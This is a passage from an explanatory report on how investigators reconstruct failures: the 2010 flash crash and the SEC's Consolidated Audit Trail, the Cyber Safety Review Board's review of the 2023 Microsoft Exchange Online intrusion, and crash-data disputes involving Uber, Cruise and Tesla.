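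ThinkAdvisor (2010) quoted the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, thanking staff for "scouring the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the events". Futures trading was easier to reconstruct because one exchange had all the orders, whereas shares traded on many exchanges and private systems, each with its own records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records investigators had. Brokers answered requests on "blue sheets", originally paper forms, which covered completed trades but left out orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Separate audit trails covered some shares and options. To combine these sources, staff had to convert them to one format and match records by the details they shared, but some had none in common. Brokers' clocks could also be off by a full second, long enough for a high-frequency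 trader to place and cancel many orders.

### Competing explanations of the crash

The E-mini records were complete and identified the account behind each order, but the cause was still disputed. The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading, and less than 9% of trading while the algorithm was running.

Others blamed high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and three co-authors used the exchange's audit trail to test that idea. They compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is evidence against the theory that these firms suddenly began selling aggressively or withdrew from the market. Their usual trading could still have made the fall worse.

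In April 2015 the Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with fraud, manipulation and spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't real. In a parallel civil case, the CFTC alleged that Sarao's program had kept up to $200 million of sell orders in the market for more than two hours before the crash, adjusting their prices so that they would not trade. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. Neither charge required proof that he caused the crash, and his program had stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

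Some accounts nevertheless treat the cause of the crash as settled. *Who Pays and How Much?*, a commentary by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, attributes the crash to abusive trading in London. An editorial republished by the American Securities Association, a trade group that has sued over the national audit trail, calls Sarao the trader behind the crash. It also argues that prosecutors charged him without such a system. But they could do so because a single exchange had recorded all his cancelled orders. If he had instead placed similar orders for shares across several exchanges and brokers, the case would have been much harder to build.

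With a complete record, investigators can establish who had orders in the market and whether those traders behaved differently than on other days. To say what would have happened without the fund or without Sarao, they also need a model of how everyone else would have reacted, because the market cannot be rerun with one trader removed.

### Following one order

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single audit trail for shares and options, which it adopted in 2012 as Rule 613. The rule required the exchanges to build it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers. The resulting Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers almost every order from the moment a customer places it. Brokers and exchanges must each report when they receive an order, send it on, change it, cancel it or complete it. Until July 2030, certain orders and quotes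 that traders call out on an exchange floor are exempt.

Suppose a customer of a small broker, Ash, wants 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each. Ash sends the order to a larger broker, Birch, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange finds a seller for 600 shares, and the customer then cancels the rest. In simplified form, the CAT receives these reports:

| Event | Who reports it | Identifiers |
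|---|---|---|
| Customer places the order | Ash | Account code, order A17 |
| Ash sends it to Birch | Ash | A17, sent as R5 |
| Birch receives it | Birch | R5, now order B88 |
| Birch sends it to the exchange | Birch | B88, sent as R9 |
| Exchange receives it | Exchange | R9, now order X301 |
| 600 shares trade | Exchange | X301 and the seller's order |
| Customer cancels 400 shares | Ash, Birch and the exchange | A17, B88 and X301 |

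Each report also gives the time and details of the order, such as its price and size. The CAT's software follows the shared numbers from A17 through R5, B88 and R9 to X301, then assigns all the reports a single CAT order number. A regulator can then trace a suspicious trade back to the customer's account code, or start with the account and find the trade. AI agents that pass tasks to one another would need similar linked identifiers.

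Ash and Birch both report the transfer between them, so a mistyped R5 causes a mismatch between their reports that somebody can correct. Trading firms have urged the SEC to drop some of this double reporting to save money. If only one firm had to report a transfer, a lost or mistaken report would be harder to notice.

Accurate clocks are the other way to put events in order. Brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official federal time. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal includes that limit but allows one second for orders handled manually. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

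Even clocks that meet the limit can put events in the wrong order. If Ash's clock is 20 milliseconds fast, Birch's is 15 milliseconds slow and the order takes 5 milliseconds to travel, Birch will appear to have received it 30 milliseconds before Ash sent it. The shared number R5 resolves this by showing that both records describe the same order, which Ash must have sent before Birch received it. But no number links the orders of two unrelated customers, so an investigator who needs to know which customer acted first may have only the clocks to rely on.

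Firms must report each day's activity by 8 a.m. the next day, and they receive notice of errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by the second day after trading. Firms have until the third day to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected and linked version by the sixth. This removes much of the gathering and matching that investigators had to do in 2010. But the CAT doesn't include futures, so anyone investigating a similar crash would still have to match its records with those of the Chicago exchange.

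### Privacy and customer data

Staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the CAT for regulatory work, including enforcement. A broker that reports to the CAT gets no protection for doing so, unlike a pilot who reports to NASA. Reporting is compulsory, and the firm on the other side of a transfer usually reports it too, so the system doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to come forward.

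The strongest objections were to collecting investors' personal data. The original plan would have put their names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers in the system. Chris Iacovella, president of the American Securities Association, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). He warned of foreign hackers and of government surveillance without a warrant. The SEC's own lapse in handling sensitive data strengthened the case against collecting so much.

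The SEC gave way on personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details the CAT already held.

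The CAT now identifies a customer only by a code. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a second number and sends that number to a separate, secure database, which converts it into the code. A regulator can use the code to follow one customer's trading across several brokers, but has to ask a broker for the customer's name. Under the existing blue-sheet system, firms normally answer requests within ten business days.

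This looks like a good compromise, since regulators can search for suspicious patterns without names and request a name only when they find one. It works less well for foreign customers, who may give different brokers different identity documents and end up with several codes. Someone trading American shares from London, as Sarao traded futures, could be harder to follow than someone in Chicago. A broader objection is that the government can still see the trades of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The SEC has asked the public whether transaction data without names raises concerns about civil liberties.

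### Twelve years of construction

Rule 613 made the exchanges and FINRA responsible for building the audit trail, and the SEC approved their plan in 2016. They chose Thesys Technologies, a trading-technology firm, to build it. The exchanges were due to start sending data in November 2017 but began a year late. In early 2019 the exchanges and FINRA replaced Thesys with a new FINRA subsidiary. Brokers joined in stages from 2020, and the exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

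The SEC was already using CAT data to inform new rules and to study how well brokers carried out orders before the CAT was finished (Lizarraga 2023, *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*).

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT equally through a company called CAT LLC. Each has one vote on the committee that runs it, even when several exchanges belong to the same corporate group. FINRA complained in 2025 that four such groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. Brokers pay part of the cost but have only an advisory role. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law doesn't allow outsiders to vote on such committees.

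### The annual cost

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Cuts reduced it to about $188 million by November 2025, and the original 2026 budget was about $156 million. Computing accounts for much of the expense. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) lists $21.4 million for cloud hosting in the first quarter.

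Costs overran mainly because the markets produced far more data than planned. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If these counts are comparable, even the first 2025 budget works out at less than half the expected cost per record. Options account for much of the growth, because firms that continually offer to buy and sell them update their prices automatically. The market produced 8.8 billion options quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion on a typical day in March 2025.

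The volume of data explains the size of the bill, but the exchanges and the SEC still had to decide how much data was worth keeping. In March 2026, the SEC approved changes that let the exchanges keep less, deleting those firms' options quotes after six months and everything else after three years. XBRL International (2026) reports that the SEC expects the whole package to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. But some cases take longer than three years to build. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, and under a three-year limit the evidence of his orders that day could have been deleted by then.

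### The 2025 court ruling and the SEC's takeover plan

CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) explains that the exchanges and FINRA at first paid the full cost of the audit trail by lending money to CAT LLC. In September 2023 the SEC approved a fee on each trade, which the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange would share equally. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued.

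On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled in the challengers' favour. The original plan expected exchanges and brokers to share the cost, but the 2023 order let the exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers. The court found the order arbitrary and told the SEC to redo its economic analysis. It did not decide whether the SEC had the power to create the CAT. The civil-liberties group NCLA (2025) argues that Congress never authorised the CAT.

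The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and brokers kept paying during the delay. Once it ended, the system had to draw on its reserve. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assumed no income for 2026 and showed the reserve of $119.1 million running out by the end of September.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a new version of the three-way split. It bars the exchanges from charging brokers a new fee simply to pass on their own share, and it ends all charges to brokers after March 2028. Opponents went back to court within days. In a brief, the Office of Senator Cotton (2026) argued that the fees also raise questions under the part of the Constitution that gives Congress control of federal spending.

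On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the CAT itself, with funding from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor. The main brokers' associations, FINRA and several large exchanges had already supported congressional funding. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, blames the current arrangement for insular decisions and cost overruns. A good argument for the change is that the agency that decides what data it needs would also have to defend the expense to Congress.

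Investors would probably still pay. The law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on the exchanges, which collect the money from brokers, who charge their customers. The exchanges also need the CAT's data to police their own members, and the SEC has not settled whether for-profit exchanges should get it free.

The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. According to FTF News, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in August that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027. The exchanges and FINRA still own the system, and FINRA's subsidiary still runs it.

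## The Cyber Safety Review Board: officials and companies investigating together

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cybersecurity failures in the United States from 2022 until January 2025. It could only ask companies for their records, whereas brokers have to send theirs to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Microsoft still gave the board a long account of how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior American officials, and the board then published a report that blamed Microsoft.

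### Members and powers

President Biden ordered the creation of the board in May 2021 through *Executive Order 14028*, which called on the government to examine what happened in any major cyber incident and apply the lessons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the board, modeled roughly on the NTSB, and its first members joined in February 2022.

The board could have up to 20 members, ExecutiveGov reported. They had to include officials from DHS, the Defense and Justice departments, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS. Others came from private organisations, including companies that sell software or security services. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists 15 people, with Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, as chair and Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as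 deputy chair. The private members served as individuals and did not represent their employers. CISA managed and funded the board, according to Burr & Forman's *Creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022).

DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) limited the board to giving advice. The board could not subpoena documents or witnesses. It also could not choose its own cases, which only the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA could assign (Hanson, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, 2026).

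The first review dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. The second examined the hacking group Lapsus$. According to Wheeler's (2024) summary for a Senate committee, that review found that phishing mostly succeeds where organisations require only a password or use an outdated second login check.

### How the hackers got into the mailboxes

When someone signs in to an email account, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail servers accept tokens with valid signatures. A thief who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without a password.

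Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but left it valid. A flaw in Microsoft's software also let tokens signed with the key open the mailboxes of companies and government agencies, so the group could read essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

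The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### A log that cost extra

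State Department security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in mid-June 2023 through an alert they had built and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log of mailbox access, called MailItemsAccessed, to flag applications that departed from the usual pattern. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June.

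Microsoft sold this log as part of a premium licence that few, if any, of the other victims had bought. But buying the log would not have been enough. The State Department had three years' experience of tracking unusual mailbox access, and the board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail. Smaller organisations would struggle to do so.

Microsoft had never collected the log for customers without the premium licence. When it told the Commerce Department on 23 June that hackers had been in the department's email, it also switched on the detailed logging, which captured only activity from then on. Microsoft shared parts of its other internal logs. It first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but later logs showed that the hackers had been reading the data since 6 June. The department could not make a complete assessment of its own.

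British investigators had the same problem, because without the detailed log they could not check what Microsoft told them about earlier access. They also spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, because Microsoft's initial advice had led them to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from those devices.

### What investigators could establish

Microsoft still identified the victims. After it revoked the stolen key, its own systems stopped signing tokens with it, so any new token signed with that key had to be a forgery. This allowed Microsoft to recognise the hackers' activity with high confidence and search its logs for more of it. Microsoft also obtained the malicious software the hackers had used to sign tokens. It believes its final count of targeted people is exact.

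Evidence also came from a server the hackers had rented from an American provider. The government used legal process to get a copy of the server's disk, and analysis later revealed one more compromised State Department account.

CISA also attempted a partial replay of the attack. Without the stolen key, it could not forge a token, so it generated legitimate ones and used them to download email in the same way as the hackers. A later examination of the hackers' tools confirmed that CISA had reproduced everything except the forgery. The test showed that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log, so anyone with that log could watch for the same method in future.

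### What stayed unknown

Nobody could establish how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break encryption. It assigned each one to a team and was still investigating nine months later.

Microsoft suspects a connection with a break-in in 2021, when the same group entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought. This is the only other intrusion by the group that Microsoft knows of, and the hackers were looking for information about identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the two events, and no log showing the key leaving its network.

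The missing records left other questions open:

- whether the group also took other keys or sensitive data;
- when the intrusion began, since the earliest known access was on 15 May but Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days, which from the day of the State Department's call reached back to about the middle of May;
- how many emails the group took from British organisations.

The uncertainty about how the key got out matters most for repairs. Microsoft fixed the flaw that let a consumer key open government email, but if it does not know how the key got out, it cannot be sure that another won't get out the same way.

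The board recommended two changes to how cloud companies keep logs. Companies should record all access to their signing keys and keep those records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years longer, or ten years or more for some valuable logs. They should also log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, keep these logs for at least six months and give them to customers at no extra charge. Six months of logs would have covered the known email thefts, but investigating the theft of a key stolen in 2021 and first misused in 2023 requires records kept for years.

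By the time the board reported, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed logs, though some other cloud companies still did. The change should make future intrusions easier to reconstruct, but small organisations may still lack the staff to detect them.

### Microsoft's explanation and its security culture

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a post explaining the theft. It said that a system crash in April 2021 had produced a file that accidentally contained the key, and that the hackers had probably taken the key from there. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had not found a file from the crash containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

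Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board reasonably disagreed, because customers who think a company has found and fixed the cause will judge the remaining risk differently from customers who know the cause has not been found.

The uncorrected post was one reason the Cyber Safety Review Board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. Another was the age of the key. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a large outage. It had not yet automated the work, and nothing alerted its staff to old keys that were still active. The board also found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of its tokens as it issues them, so it can reject one it never issued.

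The board concluded that Microsoft had given security investment and risk management too low a priority. It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan with deadlines for security reforms, and that the company consider delaying new features until it had made substantial improvements. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a board member, credits Microsoft with significant work since then, including its Secure Future Initiative.

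### Competitors in the room

The mix of members gave the board expertise, but it also put people from competing companies in a position to judge Microsoft. The report does not list Adkins, the Google executive, among the members who took part, and does not explain why. Dmitri Alperovitch, who acted as deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Google, Amazon and Oracle, which also sell cloud services, described their safeguards to the board, and Microsoft's compared badly.

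In 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked DHS to review the board's structure before appointing new members. Hanson reported that Garbarino complained the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. The NTSB limits such conflicts by leaving the analysis to its own staff.

Microsoft's competitors probably had little effect on the most damaging findings. Microsoft itself told the board about the unretired key and the mistaken post, and admitted it did not know how the hackers got the key. The comparison with other providers is easier to question because it relied partly on what those providers chose to tell the board about themselves.

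### Would a subpoena have helped?

Silvers and Alperovitch thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and wrote that they believed it had answered their questions as well as it could. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* calls the board's report a "well-earned rebuke", but argues that the board gave the company the benefit of the doubt. The case is good evidence for defenders of voluntary cooperation, because Microsoft talked to the board at length and the report still criticised it.

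A subpoena would probably have added little in this case. When the board asked whether Microsoft would correct its post, the company declined to describe its deliberations because they involved legal advice, which a subpoena usually cannot compel a company to disclose. The board also could not have obtained logs that Microsoft had never kept, whatever its legal powers.

But Microsoft sells a great deal to the federal government and has strong reasons to stay on good terms with it. A smaller or foreign company might refuse to cooperate. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and still gets plenty of voluntary help.

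The board's dependence on officials to assign its cases may have been a bigger weakness. It never reviewed the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a tampered software update. Biden's order had made that review the board's first task, but DHS, part of the same government whose defences had failed, assigned it Log4j instead.

Wheeler saw some sense in starting with simple investigations because they can build trust in a new institution. At the same Senate hearing, Herr (2024) pointed out that the country's first body for investigating air accidents dated from the 1920s and did not reach its present form until the 1970s. The Cyber Safety Review Board had much less time to develop, as it existed for only about three years.

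### The dismissals of January 2025

DHS dismissed the board's members as President Trump's second term began, and gave cost-cutting as the reason. They were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had breached American telephone networks. Four Democratic senators later wrote that the review had effectively ended on 20 January 2025. The board never published findings from the review.

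Congress is still working on a response to those intrusions. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal for a group of officials and companies to write voluntary security practices for the industry. The senators who introduced it did not have the independent account that the board was preparing.

By November 2026 DHS had not announced any new members, and no other body had taken over the board's work. Within six days that month, Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the FAA stopped departures nationwide, a software fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and the NSA's classified internal network went down. Officials attributed none of the failures to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own report on its outage, the FAA investigated together with the contractor that had been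 installing a router, and no federal agency published an account of all four.

*Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) argues that such explanations may be accurate but are self-serving, and that the old board, though imperfect, would have been useful here. The board might not have taken the cases, however. Its charter covered accidents as well as attacks, but none of its three reviews dealt with an accidental outage.

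### An executive order and a statute

DHS had tried to write the board into law with *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, MeriTalk reported that Representative Ritchie Torres planned his own bill. The board still had no basis in statute when the administration changed.

The new administration could therefore stop the board's work without a vote in Congress, or even repealing Biden's order. It dismissed the members, which ended an unfinished investigation. A statute could have given members fixed terms and required the government to review certain incidents. A president could still have left seats empty and Congress could still have withheld money, but abolishing the board would have required another law. A board's permanence also affects how far companies cooperate, because a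 company deciding how candid to be has to consider who will hold its answers in a few years.

Two bills from late 2026 would create a successor to the board with AI in its remit. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the one that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September. The new body would have five members, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. They could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses, but would not assign legal fault.

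The other is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Torres and a Republican, Morgan Luttrell, introduced in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as one of several proposals that followed the outages. It would put the new board inside CISA, which, Rosenzweig notes, has had no leader since January 2025. Both bills are in committee, and if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

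## Automated vehicles: crash records held by the manufacturer

A car that drives itself, or helps a person drive, records what its sensors detected and what its software decided. The company that built the system usually chooses what to record, keeps the data on its own servers and has the best tools for reading it, even though it is a likely defendant after a crash.

Some cars have an automated driving system, which does all the driving, at least on certain roads. Others have driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which controls speed and steering while the human driver remains responsible. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, requires crash reports and oversees recalls. The NTSB investigates a small number of road crashes, in much the same way as it investigates air accidents.

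### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

Uber gave investigators its data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The timeline below condenses the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

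| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, meaning unknown (lidar) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
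| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
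| 0.02 | 39.0 | None | Operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | None | Operator brakes |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, so the fault was in how the software tracked her and predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. She was walking across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stand still or move along it. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

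Uber had programmed the one-second hold because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary braking. The company relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert her when the hold began. After the hold, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could not do so, and the system did not use it even to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

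### From the operator to the company

A camera facing the operator showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events. Her statement was inconsistent with the tablet's log, and records that police obtained from video companies showed that her account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

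The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. If the investigation had relied only on data from the car, it might have ended there. But interviews and company documents showed why her inattention had gone unnoticed and why so much depended on her:

- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators. When they did, over about ten months, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos.
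- Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but did not design the software to expect them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.
- The company had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly, and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Firing the operator would have left most of these conditions in place. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the hold on braking, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in each car.

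Uber then replayed the recorded conditions with newer software. In the simulation, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in 20 variations of her movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had a stake in these results, and Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided better evidence by driving the same model of Volvo at a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

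Volvo's modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data, enough to check the speeds in Uber's log but not how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. Investigators depended on Uber for the classification data, though it was so damaging to the company that there is little reason to doubt it. The dashboard video was misleading. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, so someone who had only the video might have concluded that no driver could have stopped. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away.

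### Cruise's report on its San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The technical cause was fairly easy to find. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error also contributed by preventing the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane.

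The dispute was over what Cruise told regulators. According to findings Cruise published from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to review its conduct, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Those who briefed officials planned to play a video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that, on the call with NHTSA, the part of the video that showed the dragging failed to play, and the employees did not mention it.

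Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video that day. But its written report left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. A second report eight days later left it out too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report to the agency on 3 November.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, waited longer for the video. A Cruise employee told the commission's staff by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission requested video on 5 October and received the full version two weeks later. Cruise then announced that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) called this claim misleading.

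Three agencies imposed financial penalties:

- The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record. They agreed to defer the prosecution for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, cooperation and a compliance programme.

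These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company owned by General Motors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had more effect when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. The chief executive and several other senior managers left.

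The missing sentence in the report mattered even though NHTSA had the essential evidence within a day of the crash, because an agency that receives many reports relies on the written accounts to decide which videos to examine. A written account also commits the company to a version of events, which made it possible to penalise Cruise for the omission.

The case also suggests that an investigation paid for by a company can be useful on the facts but more lenient about the company's intent than prosecutors are. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and sharply criticised Cruise's leaders, but found that the evidence did not establish that they had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Prosecutors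 gave Cruise credit for the law firm's review.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had looked away to pick up his phone.

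According to the trial transcripts that Electrek (2025) examined, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" within about three minutes of the crash. The snapshot included what the car's cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

Thadani and Siddiqui describe the search for that file in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer containing the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

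Tesla told the victims' lawyers for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected that this could destroy evidence because the computer might update its software when it started. He worked from a copy of its memory instead and found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

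A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy of the crash data in the company's central database. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the cost of recovering it.

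Both sides then used the data at trial. It showed that the software had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which the car would cover in roughly 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching. Those distances do not establish how much time he would have had, because an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road before the software detected anything on it.

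Another Tesla log helped the victims' case. It recorded that Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and then back into drive.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the evidence about missing data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant". The evidence was relevant to whether the jury could trust Tesla's account, though nobody can say how much it affected the award.

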